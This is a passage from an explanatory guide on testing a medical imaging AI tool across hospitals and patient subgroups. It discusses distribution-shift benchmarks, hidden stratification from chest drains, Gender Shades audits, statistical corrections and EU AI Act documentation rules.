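Large falls in accuracy still occur. The classifier in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) was 96.6% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the other two. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that pathology models pretrained on large slide collections still picked up which institution a slide came from, and that tools built on them did worse on data from elsewhere. *PRISM* transferred eight such models between every pair of Camelyon17 hospitals and found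 that calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, depended mostly on the hospital where the model was tested. Providers should therefore recheck confidence scores at each new hospital.

Scores from different kinds of models also need separate rankings. WILDS has one ranking for networks trained from scratch and another for pretrained models and methods designed for stain differences. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026), which uses the official hospital split with a pretrained model, states that its results are not meant as a standard entry.

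### Collections chosen for their large falls

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large fall in performance, so their table is not evidence that performance always falls sharply in new places. They also describe several datasets that they left out. In one collection of driving scenes, models that listed the objects in an image lost little accuracy when the weather, time of day or location changed. In online reviews, many shifts between product categories and years had only modest effects.

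WILDS also excluded data on police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a suspect had a weapon. Accuracy differed widely between districts and racial groups, but training a model on the groups with the worst results did not help, so a distribution shift was not the cause. The police data may be less reliable for those groups. Because WILDS selected its datasets this way, it shows that natural shifts can seriously harm performance, but not how often they do.

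*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets that change over time: school yearbook photos, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research papers. Average performance fell by 20% between the training period and later years, but the benchmark again included only datasets with a substantial fall. None of the 13 training methods tested closed the gap.

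Their two testing methods are still useful to a provider. The simpler one trains on everything up to a cut-off date and tests on everything after it. In the yearbook task, the model learns to identify a student's gender from photos taken before 1970 and is tested on later photos, in which hairstyles have changed. The other method imitates a product with regular updates. It trains the model on data up to one date, tests it on the next few periods, then moves the date forward and repeats. Both measure performance in the worst period as well as the average.

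TableShift, which Gardner, Popović and Schmidt published in 2023, is a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use data in tables, from areas such as finance, education and health. The drop in accuracy on shifted data was closely related to changes in how common each answer was. A bank can measure part of that change before it runs any model by comparing default rates in its old and new markets. In the TableShift tests, models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on shifted data, a pattern that researchers had already been debating for images.

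### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

A provider cannot assume that making the tool as accurate as possible at the original hospitals will also make it accurate elsewhere.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was a very good predictor of accuracy on new photographs, such as the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues. To identify models that did better than this pattern, they defined effective robustness as

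ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach. If standard tools that are 90% accurate at their original hospitals usually score 84% at a new one, a tool that scores 86% there has an effective robustness of two points.

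Most techniques for improving robustness had almost no effect on this measure. Robustness to image corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt test set. Robustness to some individual corruptions, including blur and changes in brightness, was a better predictor than the average. Training on far more data helped in several cases, but not reliably. One network trained on 300 million images still did slightly worse than the pattern predicted.

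A good result on simulated noise is therefore weak evidence of how the lung tool will perform at a new hospital. The correlation comes from everyday photographs and may be higher or lower for X-rays, so a provider that wants to rely on it has to show that it holds for X-rays.

Effective robustness is less useful for deciding whether a product may be sold. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under distribution shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They fairly describe the first as more robust, but if the shift were a move to a new hospital, patients there would be slightly better off with the second. A pass mark should apply to accuracy at the new hospital, with the size of the fall reported beside it.

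In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photos. They converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, the results for many models fell close to a straight line. For satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data. Training a model on more data or for longer moved it along the line but rarely off it.

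They also give a simple mathematical case in which this happens. Two classes form two round clouds of points, and the shift brings the clouds closer together by a factor α, changes their width by a factor γ, and moves them a little in a random direction. When each point has very many coordinates, the random movement hardly matters, and for any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of the shift

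Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ordinary accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, 95% to 88%, and 99% to 95%. The models keep their ranking, but all of them lose accuracy. A provider can't use the formula for the next hospital without knowing α/γ there.

The most important exception for medical AI is in the same paper, which found no linear relationship on Camelyon17 between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the fifth hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the fifth ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship tighter. Strong artificial variation of the training images reduced the spread, but a lot remained. Miller and colleagues suspect that the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital may be part of the reason.

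The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after a shift. For example, a tool might memorise radiologists' mistakes by using incidental details such as background texture. Relying on these details would do little harm at the old hospital, where they stay the same, but would cause errors at a new one.

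In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a straight line is a warning sign in a benchmark meant to expose shortcuts. If models that rely on a shortcut still do best on the shifted test, the shift probably left the shortcut intact. Suppose the lung tool recognises chest drains, and doctors at the new hospital also insert them before taking the X-ray. The tool would do well there too, but the test wouldn't show how it performs at hospitals that take the X-ray first.

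The two camps disagree less than it seems. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data is well established for many collections of everyday photographs and satellite images, and it is a good reason to prefer the more accurate of two models when nothing else is known. But it did not hold for the hospital data, the case that matters here. Nobody can tell in advance how the next hospital's data will differ, so high accuracy at the original hospitals can't replace testing at other hospitals.

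### Choosing a version without the test hospital's data

Models with equal scores at the old hospitals can differ greatly at a new one. Choosing the version that does best at the new hospital would turn that hospital's test data into validation data.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, a 2020 paper by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared ways of choosing a model, including two that need no data from the test domain. One sets aside some examples from every training domain, and the other sets aside a whole training domain. Koh and colleagues report that the first led to better results in new domains in that study, but that the second was as good or better in their own study, WILDS. They suggest that the datasets may explain the difference, because WILDS tends to have many similar domains, while the earlier study had a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. According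 to Taori and colleagues, the earlier study also found that ordinary training did at least as well as eight methods designed for new domains.

With three development hospitals, the lung tool's provider can't be sure which rule is better. It can use both, as long as it writes down the choice and doesn't use the test hospitals to make it. It should also expect the score at any hospital used for choosing to be too high. Koh and colleagues stopped training their Camelyon17 networks when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, and they give this as one reason the fourth hospital's score was so far above the fifth's.

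### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

A study of chest X-rays shows how testing on data from several hospitals can give misleading results even if no patient is in both the training and test sets. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University.

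A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Part of the explanation is that a network could identify which of the two systems an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have given an AUROC of 0.861. When the researchers made pneumonia equally common in the training data from both systems, performance no longer dropped much on images from Indiana.

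The networks scored significantly lower at an outside hospital than at the original one in three of five comparisons, but not in the other two. The unpredictability of these drops is as strong a reason to test at new hospitals as the drops themselves.

The lung tool's provider can calculate the AUROC separately for each hospital, so that recognising the hospital does not raise the result. The provider should also compare the share of cases at each hospital before pooling the training data.

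*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) ran a similar test with two public X-ray collections, training models on CheXpert and testing them on ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images from other hospitals. The collections differ markedly in how common the diseases are, the angle of the X-rays and image contrast. A lower score on ChestX-ray14 would show that some difference matters but not which one, because all three change together.

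### Leaving out whole hospitals, devices and periods

A provider that builds its own test has to decide before development begins which data to leave out. If it wants to claim that the lung tool works at new hospitals, it leaves out every image from certain hospitals. It must not use those images to set the contrast correction or the alarm threshold either. The same radiologists should label the X-rays from both groups of hospitals, using the same written definition.

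During development, the provider can hold out each hospital in turn to estimate how well its training procedure works at a new one. The model it sells will have trained on data from all of these hospitals, so the conformity test needs data from others.

The effect of a new device is harder to separate from the effect of its patients, but a study of smartphones in two German mines found a way to isolate the device. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person underground from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. In the first mine, the person carried three phones in one bracket, so all three recorded the same walk and differed only as devices. Hospitals cannot X-ray patients twice just to compare machines, but if a hospital has an old and a new machine in neighbouring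 rooms and sends patients to whichever is free, the two groups should be similar.

Platte and colleagues trained 112 versions of their system under three different splits. The score was precision, the share of reported locations that were correct, averaged over 95 combinations of place and walking direction:

| Test data | Median score |
|---|---|
| Random split of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone absent from training | 0.797 |
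| A person and a phone absent from training | 0.532 |

The random split overstated the system's performance so much partly because of leakage. The system reads the recordings in windows of up to 700 measurements, and neighbouring windows may start only one measurement apart. Two full-length windows can therefore share 699 of their 700 values, and a random split puts such near-copies in both the training and test sets.

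The random split was also useless for choosing a version. Among the 96 versions whose input was informative enough to learn from, rankings under the random split had almost no correlation with rankings on a new phone (−0.05) or a new person (−0.11). The new-phone and new-person rankings agreed closely with each other (0.82). This is probably the best argument for using shifted data during development as well as at the end, although only two people took part in each mine.

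The researchers returned to the first mine 34 months later with a phone that had not existed when they trained the models. Only 42 of the 95 combinations were still accessible. On those, the best type of model scored 0.422, down from its original 0.656. Counting the inaccessible combinations as zero lowered the score to 0.187, so half of the apparent fall had nothing to do with the model. Some of the rest came from location markers that the researchers had to put back from old plans. A provider that tests the lung tool on later X-rays should likewise check what else has changed, such as which patients the hospital still treats, before it blames the tool's age.

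Platte and colleagues' rule for approving a system is less convincing. They train the same design many times, take the score that 95% of the trained models exceed, and require it to be at least five or ten times the score from guessing. Looking at the weak results is sensible, because in one design 34 of 77 training runs failed completely and the average was still far better than guessing. But guessing is a very low standard when there are 42 possible answers. One system passed the stricter version of the rule with a score of 0.39 after the 34 months, so roughly six in ten of its reported locations were wrong. Platte and colleagues connect their method to the AI Act's requirement for metrics and thresholds set in advance, without claiming to give a legal assessment. Under the Act, the threshold has to suit the intended purpose, and a rescue team would need a much higher score than 0.39.

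### Four new hospitals and an average of 0.855

Suppose the lung tool's provider has kept four further hospitals out of development. It tests the finished tool on 100 patients with a collapsed lung at each:

| Hospital | Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.84 to 0.95 |
| B | 89 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| C | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
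| D | 72 of 100 | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| All four | 342 of 400 | 0.855 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

The tool fails under the provider's own rule because the lower end of the interval is below the pass mark of 0.85, although the average of about 0.855 is just above it. The average would be misleading even if the tool had passed, because the tool didn't perform at about that level in any of the four hospitals. It found about nine in ten cases at three of them and missed more than a quarter at the fourth.

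Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if all four hospitals had the same true sensitivity, differences this large would occur about once in 5,000 tests. Good results at hospitals A, B and C do not benefit patients at hospital D. The average also depends on the mix of hospitals. It would be 0.90 without hospital D and 0.83 with a second hospital like D.

The provider should set a rule for individual hospitals before the test. Requiring each hospital's whole interval to exceed 0.85 would be too strict with 100 cases per hospital, since a tool with a true sensitivity of 0.90 everywhere would pass at all four only about 1% of the time. A more practical rule is that no hospital's interval may lie entirely below 0.85. Hospital D clearly breaks this rule. But the rule is lenient and would miss a hospital where the tool's true sensitivity is 0.80 about two times in three, so a provider that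 can collect more cases per hospital should do so.

The provider next has to find out what is different about hospital D. At the original hospitals, the tool detected 96% of collapsed lungs in standing patients and 72% in bedridden patients. If 90 of hospital D's 100 patients were bedridden, the expected sensitivity would be 74%, and the mix of patients would explain nearly all of the drop. If only 25 were bedridden, the expected sensitivity would be 90%, and the provider would have to check the machines, the image processing and the labels. The provider is not allowed to drop hospital D as an outlier, and if it retrains the tool on that hospital's images, it needs to use another hospital for the next test.

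Results from four hospitals are weak evidence of how a tool will perform at a fifth. If all five are drawn at random from the hospitals where the provider will sell the tool, the fifth has a one in five chance of being the worst of them, and the data set no limit on how poor its result could be. A standard 95% prediction interval, which assumes that sensitivity is normally distributed across hospitals, gives 0.855 ± 0.32 for the fifth hospital, a range from 0.53 to the maximum of 1.

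Better results would help less than one might hope. If a tool is truly good enough at all n hospitals in a random sample, the provider can be 95% confident only that the share of hospitals where it falls short is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 53% for four hospitals, 26% for ten and 14% for 20. The provider would need 59 hospitals to get below 5%. More patients from the same four hospitals would narrow the intervals in the table without changing any of these percentages.

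Real test hospitals aren't a random sample. They tend to have research staff, good archives and an interest in AI, so results at other hospitals may be worse. Few providers can test at 59 hospitals, so those that can't should claim less. They can name the conditions they have tested, choose hospitals that differ in machines and patients, and ask each new customer to run the tool in the background on its own X-rays before relying on it.

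### When a WILDS score is evidence about a product

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a system robust in one setting may not be robust in another. A WILDS score is therefore irrelevant to the lung tool, because the collection contains no X-rays, and a network that performs well on images from new wildlife cameras may still fail on images from a new X-ray machine.

A provider that sells a detector for breast cancer in lymph nodes, by contrast, can run a natural shift test on the right kind of tissue by testing the finished product on the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, as long as it hasn't trained or tuned on that hospital's slides. It should also check that the slides weren't in the pretraining data. It should report that the test covers ten slides from one Dutch hospital, and that half the patches contain tumour, a much higher share than in routine work. The score is calculated on patches rather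 than patients, so it can't be used as the product's declared sensitivity.

More often, the published score will come from a different model that shares only the product's design or training method. Such a score is some evidence about the method but almost none about the product, since even the ten identically built Camelyon17 networks got different scores on data from the fifth hospital.

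## Breaking the average down by group

The lung tool found 360 of the 400 collapsed lungs in its conformity test and passed with a sensitivity of 0.90. The provider then asks a radiologist to mark which of those 400 X-rays show a chest drain. (All figures for the tool are invented.)

| | Cases | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 280 | 276 | 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
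| No chest drain | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| All | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

The patients who need the tool are those without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet. The tool misses three in ten of them, and the whole interval for its sensitivity in this group is below the pass mark of 0.85. It would have had to find 110 of these 120 cases to pass on this group alone. Most of its correct alarms (276 of 360) are for patients whose doctors already know about the collapse.

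The overall sensitivity S is a weighted sum of the sensitivities in the groups:

S = Σ w(g) × S(g),

where w(g) is the share of cases that belong to group g. Here, 0.70 × 0.986 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.90. The weights depend only on how many cases each group has in the test set, and treated patients have the most. The tool could have found as few as 78 of the 120 untreated cases (65%) and still passed overall. At a hospital that uses it only on new arrivals, almost nobody would have a drain yet, and sensitivity would be close to 0.70.

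Worst-group performance is the lowest score S(g) of any group. WILDS uses it for CivilComments, for example. For the lung tool it is 70%, but the provider learned this only after somebody labelled the drains. Before that, the lowest score the provider knew of was 72%, for bedridden patients.

### Hidden stratification

The example is based on a real case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or not. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the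 average mostly reflected patients in little danger rather than those with an untreated collapse, which can be fatal.

Hidden stratification occurs when a class such as "collapsed lung" contains unlabelled subsets on which the system performs differently. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found it where a subset was rare, badly labelled or hard to see, or where something irrelevant, such as a drain, usually accompanied the condition. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the interval for that figure runs from about 77% to 96%.

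Later work also used the drains to explain why networks that detect collapsed lungs had performed unequally for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of both. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that drains were more common among men in some parts of the data. In the CheXpert collection, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in the ordinary test set, but not after the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes. A provider that compared results only by sex might have looked for an anatomical cause and missed the effect of the drains.

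The drain labels are a weak point in this research. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the collapsed lungs in their ChestX-ray14 test set. Olesen and colleagues used labels for the same collection that came partly from non-experts, and those labels marked drains in under half of the collapsed lungs.

Researchers are still working on the drain problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses test sets with equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of collapse and drain. The lung tool's provider should do the same, because images of patients who still have a drain but no longer have a collapsed lung show whether the drain alone triggers the alarm. The study labelled many of its images with a second network and discarded the uncertain ones. For a conformity test, a radiologist should label the images, since the discarded ones are probably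 those where the drain is hardest to see.

### Gender Shades

The best-known test of this kind concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran three commercial products on the portraits, with these error rates:

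| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but about 70% of Microsoft's errors. A breakdown by sex or skin type alone would have understated the error rate for this group. This is clearest with Face++, whose very good results on darker-skinned men would have raised its average for darker-skinned people.

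Poor photographs could have caused the higher error rates for darker-skinned women, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on only the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, and the error rates for darker-skinned women were still 24% to 36%. Microsoft and Face++ made no errors on the lighter-skinned women in this subset, but there were only 27 of them, so a true error rate of 12% would still be compatible with the data.

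All three companies released new versions within about seven months. By August 2018, the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for this group, but it had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Counting every answer gave 17%. A provider's group results should therefore include low-confidence answers.

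Face software still performs differently across groups. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found differences between men and women of nearly 3 points for Microsoft and nearly 10 for Face++ on photographs of cricketers from richer countries. Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reported that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of young men born in Poland and about one in 1,550 pairs of young men born in Ghana.

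According to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, researchers have also questioned whether Fitzpatrick skin types are valid and repeatable enough for fairness tests, because the scale wasn't designed as a general measure of skin tone. These doubts would matter for a gap of two points between neighbouring types, but they don't undermine a gap of 20 or 30 points between two broad groups.

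### Group gaps in another country

Good results for each group at the original hospitals may not carry over to new ones. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a chest X-ray model on PadChest, a collection from a different country, and compared how often the model missed each of 48 findings across groups. Miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings. Miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 findings.

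The pattern by age is hard to dismiss, but the largest individual figures are doubtful. The biggest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points, is for a finding with only 102 cases. The study gives it an interval from 22.5 to 26.0, but a difference between two groups of about 50 people would normally have a margin of 12 points or more either way. Chance alone would also often produce a gap of more than 5 points with so few cases. The 100-point gap between young and old for tracheostomy tubes comes from 163 cases across all ages, so one of the two groups may have been very small.

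### Choosing the groups

The provider should list its groups before the test. Some should be based on the characteristics in discrimination law, which are sex, age, ethnic origin and disability. Others should come from the risk analysis and cover patients for whom an error would be especially harmful, such as those without a drain or in intensive care. The rest should reflect known causes of failure, such as the make of machine, low doses and ECG cables. As *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out, whoever collects the data also has to record these details at the time. Otherwise nobody will be able to identify the groups later.

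Few developers seem to break results down by group. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound and found that 11 had compared results across groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 had set a threshold for fairness in advance.

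The list should include intersections, meaning combinations of characteristics. For the lung tool, combining position and drain gives:

| Cases found | Chest drain | No chest drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 218 of 220 (99%) | 70 of 80 (88%) | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| In bed | 58 of 60 (97%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| All | 276 of 280 (99%) | 84 of 120 (70%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

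The tool misses almost two thirds of collapsed lungs in bedridden patients without a drain, even though it detects 72% in all bedridden patients and 70% in all patients without a drain. The group has only 40 cases, but even the upper end of the interval for its detection rate (22% to 50%) is far below the pass mark.

The provider should compare groups at the alarm threshold the product uses. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model for detecting enlarged hearts had an AUROC of 0.86 both for Black patients and for all patients together. At the model's threshold, however, sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 47% overall, while specificity was 89% for Black patients and 94% overall. The model therefore had a lower rate of missed cases among Black patients but a higher rate of false alarms. Which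 group fares worst depends on the metric, so the lung tool also needs specificity broken down by group.

A gap may also arise because one group has harder cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group. Matching the groups helps to explain a gap, but the raw figures are still needed, because if women at the three hospitals have smaller collapses and the tool misses more of them, those women wait longer whatever the reason for the gap.

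### Cases per group and repeated comparisons

If every group has to pass separately, each one needs about 363 cases to give the tool an 80% chance of passing in that group. Bedridden patients without a drain make up a tenth of the cases, so finding 363 of them would take about 3,630 cases of collapsed lung, which the three hospitals would need about six years to collect.

The provider can collect extra cases from the small groups and weight the results when it calculates the average. It can also set a lower floor for small groups. About 54 cases are enough to show that sensitivity is above 0.75 in a group where it is really 0.90. But the provider has to justify that floor by the harm it would permit, and should not choose it for patients without a drain just because they are harder to find.

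Comparing many groups produces false findings. If the provider compares 20 groups with the average, each at the usual 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, when the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction tests each group at 0.05/20 instead. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method uses p-values, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

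p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i/m.

The provider reports the groups up to that rank, and on average at most 5% of the findings are false. *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) used this method and found no difference between the sexes. It also gives the number of cases and a confidence interval for each make of scanner. Every group table should include both for each group.

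However, a correction also makes the test more likely to miss a group in which the tool performs badly. Suppose the tool's true sensitivity in a group of 40 cases is 0.75. An uncorrected test detects that this is below 0.85 a little over 40% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups reduces this to under 20%. In a safety test, missing a bad group is usually worse than investigating a good one, so the provider should also show the uncorrected intervals and check suspicious groups on new patients. A rule that every listed group must pass needs no correction, because adding groups never makes it easier for a bad tool to pass. The result for patients without a drain would remain significant even after a correction for 100 groups.

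### Why the lowest score exaggerates the gap

Suppose a tool finds exactly 90% of collapsed lungs in every group, and the provider divides 400 cases into ten groups of 40. By chance, the lowest group will score about 82% on average and the highest about 97%, an apparent gap of about 14 points even though the tool works equally well in every group. In about two tests out of three, at least one group will score 82.5% or lower. For the same reason, the highest-scoring of 20 versions of a tool looks better than it is.

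The more groups a provider examines, the more likely it is that at least one will score low by chance. A provider that examines 50 groups will usually report a lower minimum than one that examines five, even if their tools are identical. An assessor who compared only the two minimums would penalise the more thorough provider.

Ratios are also unstable when errors are few. For the lung tool, one more missed case among the 220 standing patients with a drain would raise their miss rate from 0.9% to 1.4% and reduce the ratio between the worst and best groups from about 72 to 48. On its *FRTE Demographics* page, the US standards institute NIST summarises group gaps in face recognition partly with this worst-to-best ratio of error rates. It also gives the worst rate divided by the average, which is less sensitive to one group's rate being low by chance.

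Pooling estimates reduces the exaggeration by moving each group's score towards the overall average, furthest where there are few cases:

pooled score = B × group score + (1 − B) × overall score, with B = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of the group's score, and τ is the standard deviation of the true sensitivities across groups. The provider can estimate τ² by subtracting the average σ² from the variance of the observed group scores. Suppose τ is 0.03. For a group of 40 cases, σ is about 0.047 and B is 0.29, so an observed score of 0.825 becomes 0.88. With 400 cases, B would be 0.80 and the same score would become 0.84.

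Pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the provider has no reason to expect any particular group to do worse. This may be reasonable for ten similar hospitals, but it is false for patients without a drain. With the same τ, the formula would raise the 35% for bedridden patients without a drain to 74%, making a severe failure look moderate. The provider should use pooled scores to decide which of many small groups to investigate, and always print the raw counts beside them. A group with a known cause of failure needs more cases of its own.

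### Searching for groups nobody recorded

The radiologist found the drain problem by looking at errors. Slice discovery methods automate part of that search by finding clusters of similar inputs on which a system does badly. The version that Olesen and colleagues developed works as follows:

1. It takes the numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final answer.
2. It compresses them to a shorter list, keeping what matters for the prediction.
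3. It groups similar images, treating cases and non-cases separately.
4. It ranks the groups by their Brier score, the average of (s − y)², where s is the network's score and y is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case.

A person then compares the worst and best groups to try to work out how they differ. To avoid being misled by small groups, Olesen and colleagues resampled each group and treated the one with the highest lower bound on its Brier score as the worst. The method found the drain problem again and suggested a new one for atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates. Among patients without atelectasis, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the images the researchers checked from the worst group, compared with 10% from the best group.

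Bissoto and colleagues applied a similar method to the enlarged-heart model, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across 15 discovered groups, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups based on recorded details such as sex, age and type of image. The wider range is partly a result of the method, which used the model's own predictions to form the groups. One group consisted almost entirely of images the model had classified as positive, which explains its sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.02. Several other groups had no clear explanation. Two with similar recorded characteristics differed in sensitivity by 24 percentage points.

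These methods can also miss groups. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried simple clustering, it separated the drains well, with drains in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. But on X-rays of arms and hands, it failed to separate the subsets they already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between machines, so clusters based on a network's internal numbers may not reflect that variation even when it causes errors.

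The best method can depend on the data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) tests two versions of a method for estimating hidden groups in eye images. The simpler version did slightly better on familiar images, while the fuller version did better on images from a handheld camera.

The provider should treat a discovered group as a hypothesis. It should search for groups in the validation data, describe each one in words that a radiologist can apply to new images, and then measure performance on it in the sealed test set. If it searches the test set instead, it will find groups on which the model did badly by chance. If nobody can describe a group, the provider can't warn hospitals about it, but it can still collect more images of that kind and look for the cause.

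### Annex IV and Article 4a

Point 3 of Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific persons or groups on which the provider intends it to be used. The annex doesn't list the groups or set a maximum gap in accuracy between them, so the provider has to justify the groups it chooses and the gap it accepts. Once the provider of the lung tool knows about the 70% figure for untreated patients, leaving it out of the documentation would be hard to defend.

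Some comparisons require sensitive data. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment inserted in place of Article 10(5), lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets six conditions:

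- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
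- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop an outside laboratory, and perhaps even a notified body, from repeating a breakdown by ethnic origin during a conformity assessment. The deletion rule may stop the provider from repeating it too. The safest course is probably to keep a table of cases and errors per group, without any individual records, and to have a second authorised person check the calculation before the provider deletes the records. Very small groups still need care, because a row with one patient may identify that patient.

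Article 4a also covers deployers, so a hospital could compare the tool's results across its own patients under the same conditions, although the article doesn't require this. According to recital 9 of the amending regulation, this permission should be available before the high-risk requirements apply, so that providers can prepare. The permission covers only work on bias, and X-rays are themselves health data, so the provider needs another legal basis for the rest of the test.

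### Making the better group worse

Critics of fairness targets object that a provider can close a gap by lowering the higher score. If the lung tool missed enough collapsed lungs in patients with a drain, both groups would score 0.70, but untreated patients would be no better off. Olesen and colleagues note that, in practice, methods that equalise groups without addressing the cause of the gap often reduce performance in the better-scoring group.

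The objection is a good reason not to use the size of the gap as a pass mark. Setting the pass mark on the worst group's score avoids the problem, because lowering the better group's score leaves the minimum at 0.70 and the tool still fails. The provider should also keep the overall pass mark and report every group's score before and after a change, so that an assessor can see which groups gained and which lost.

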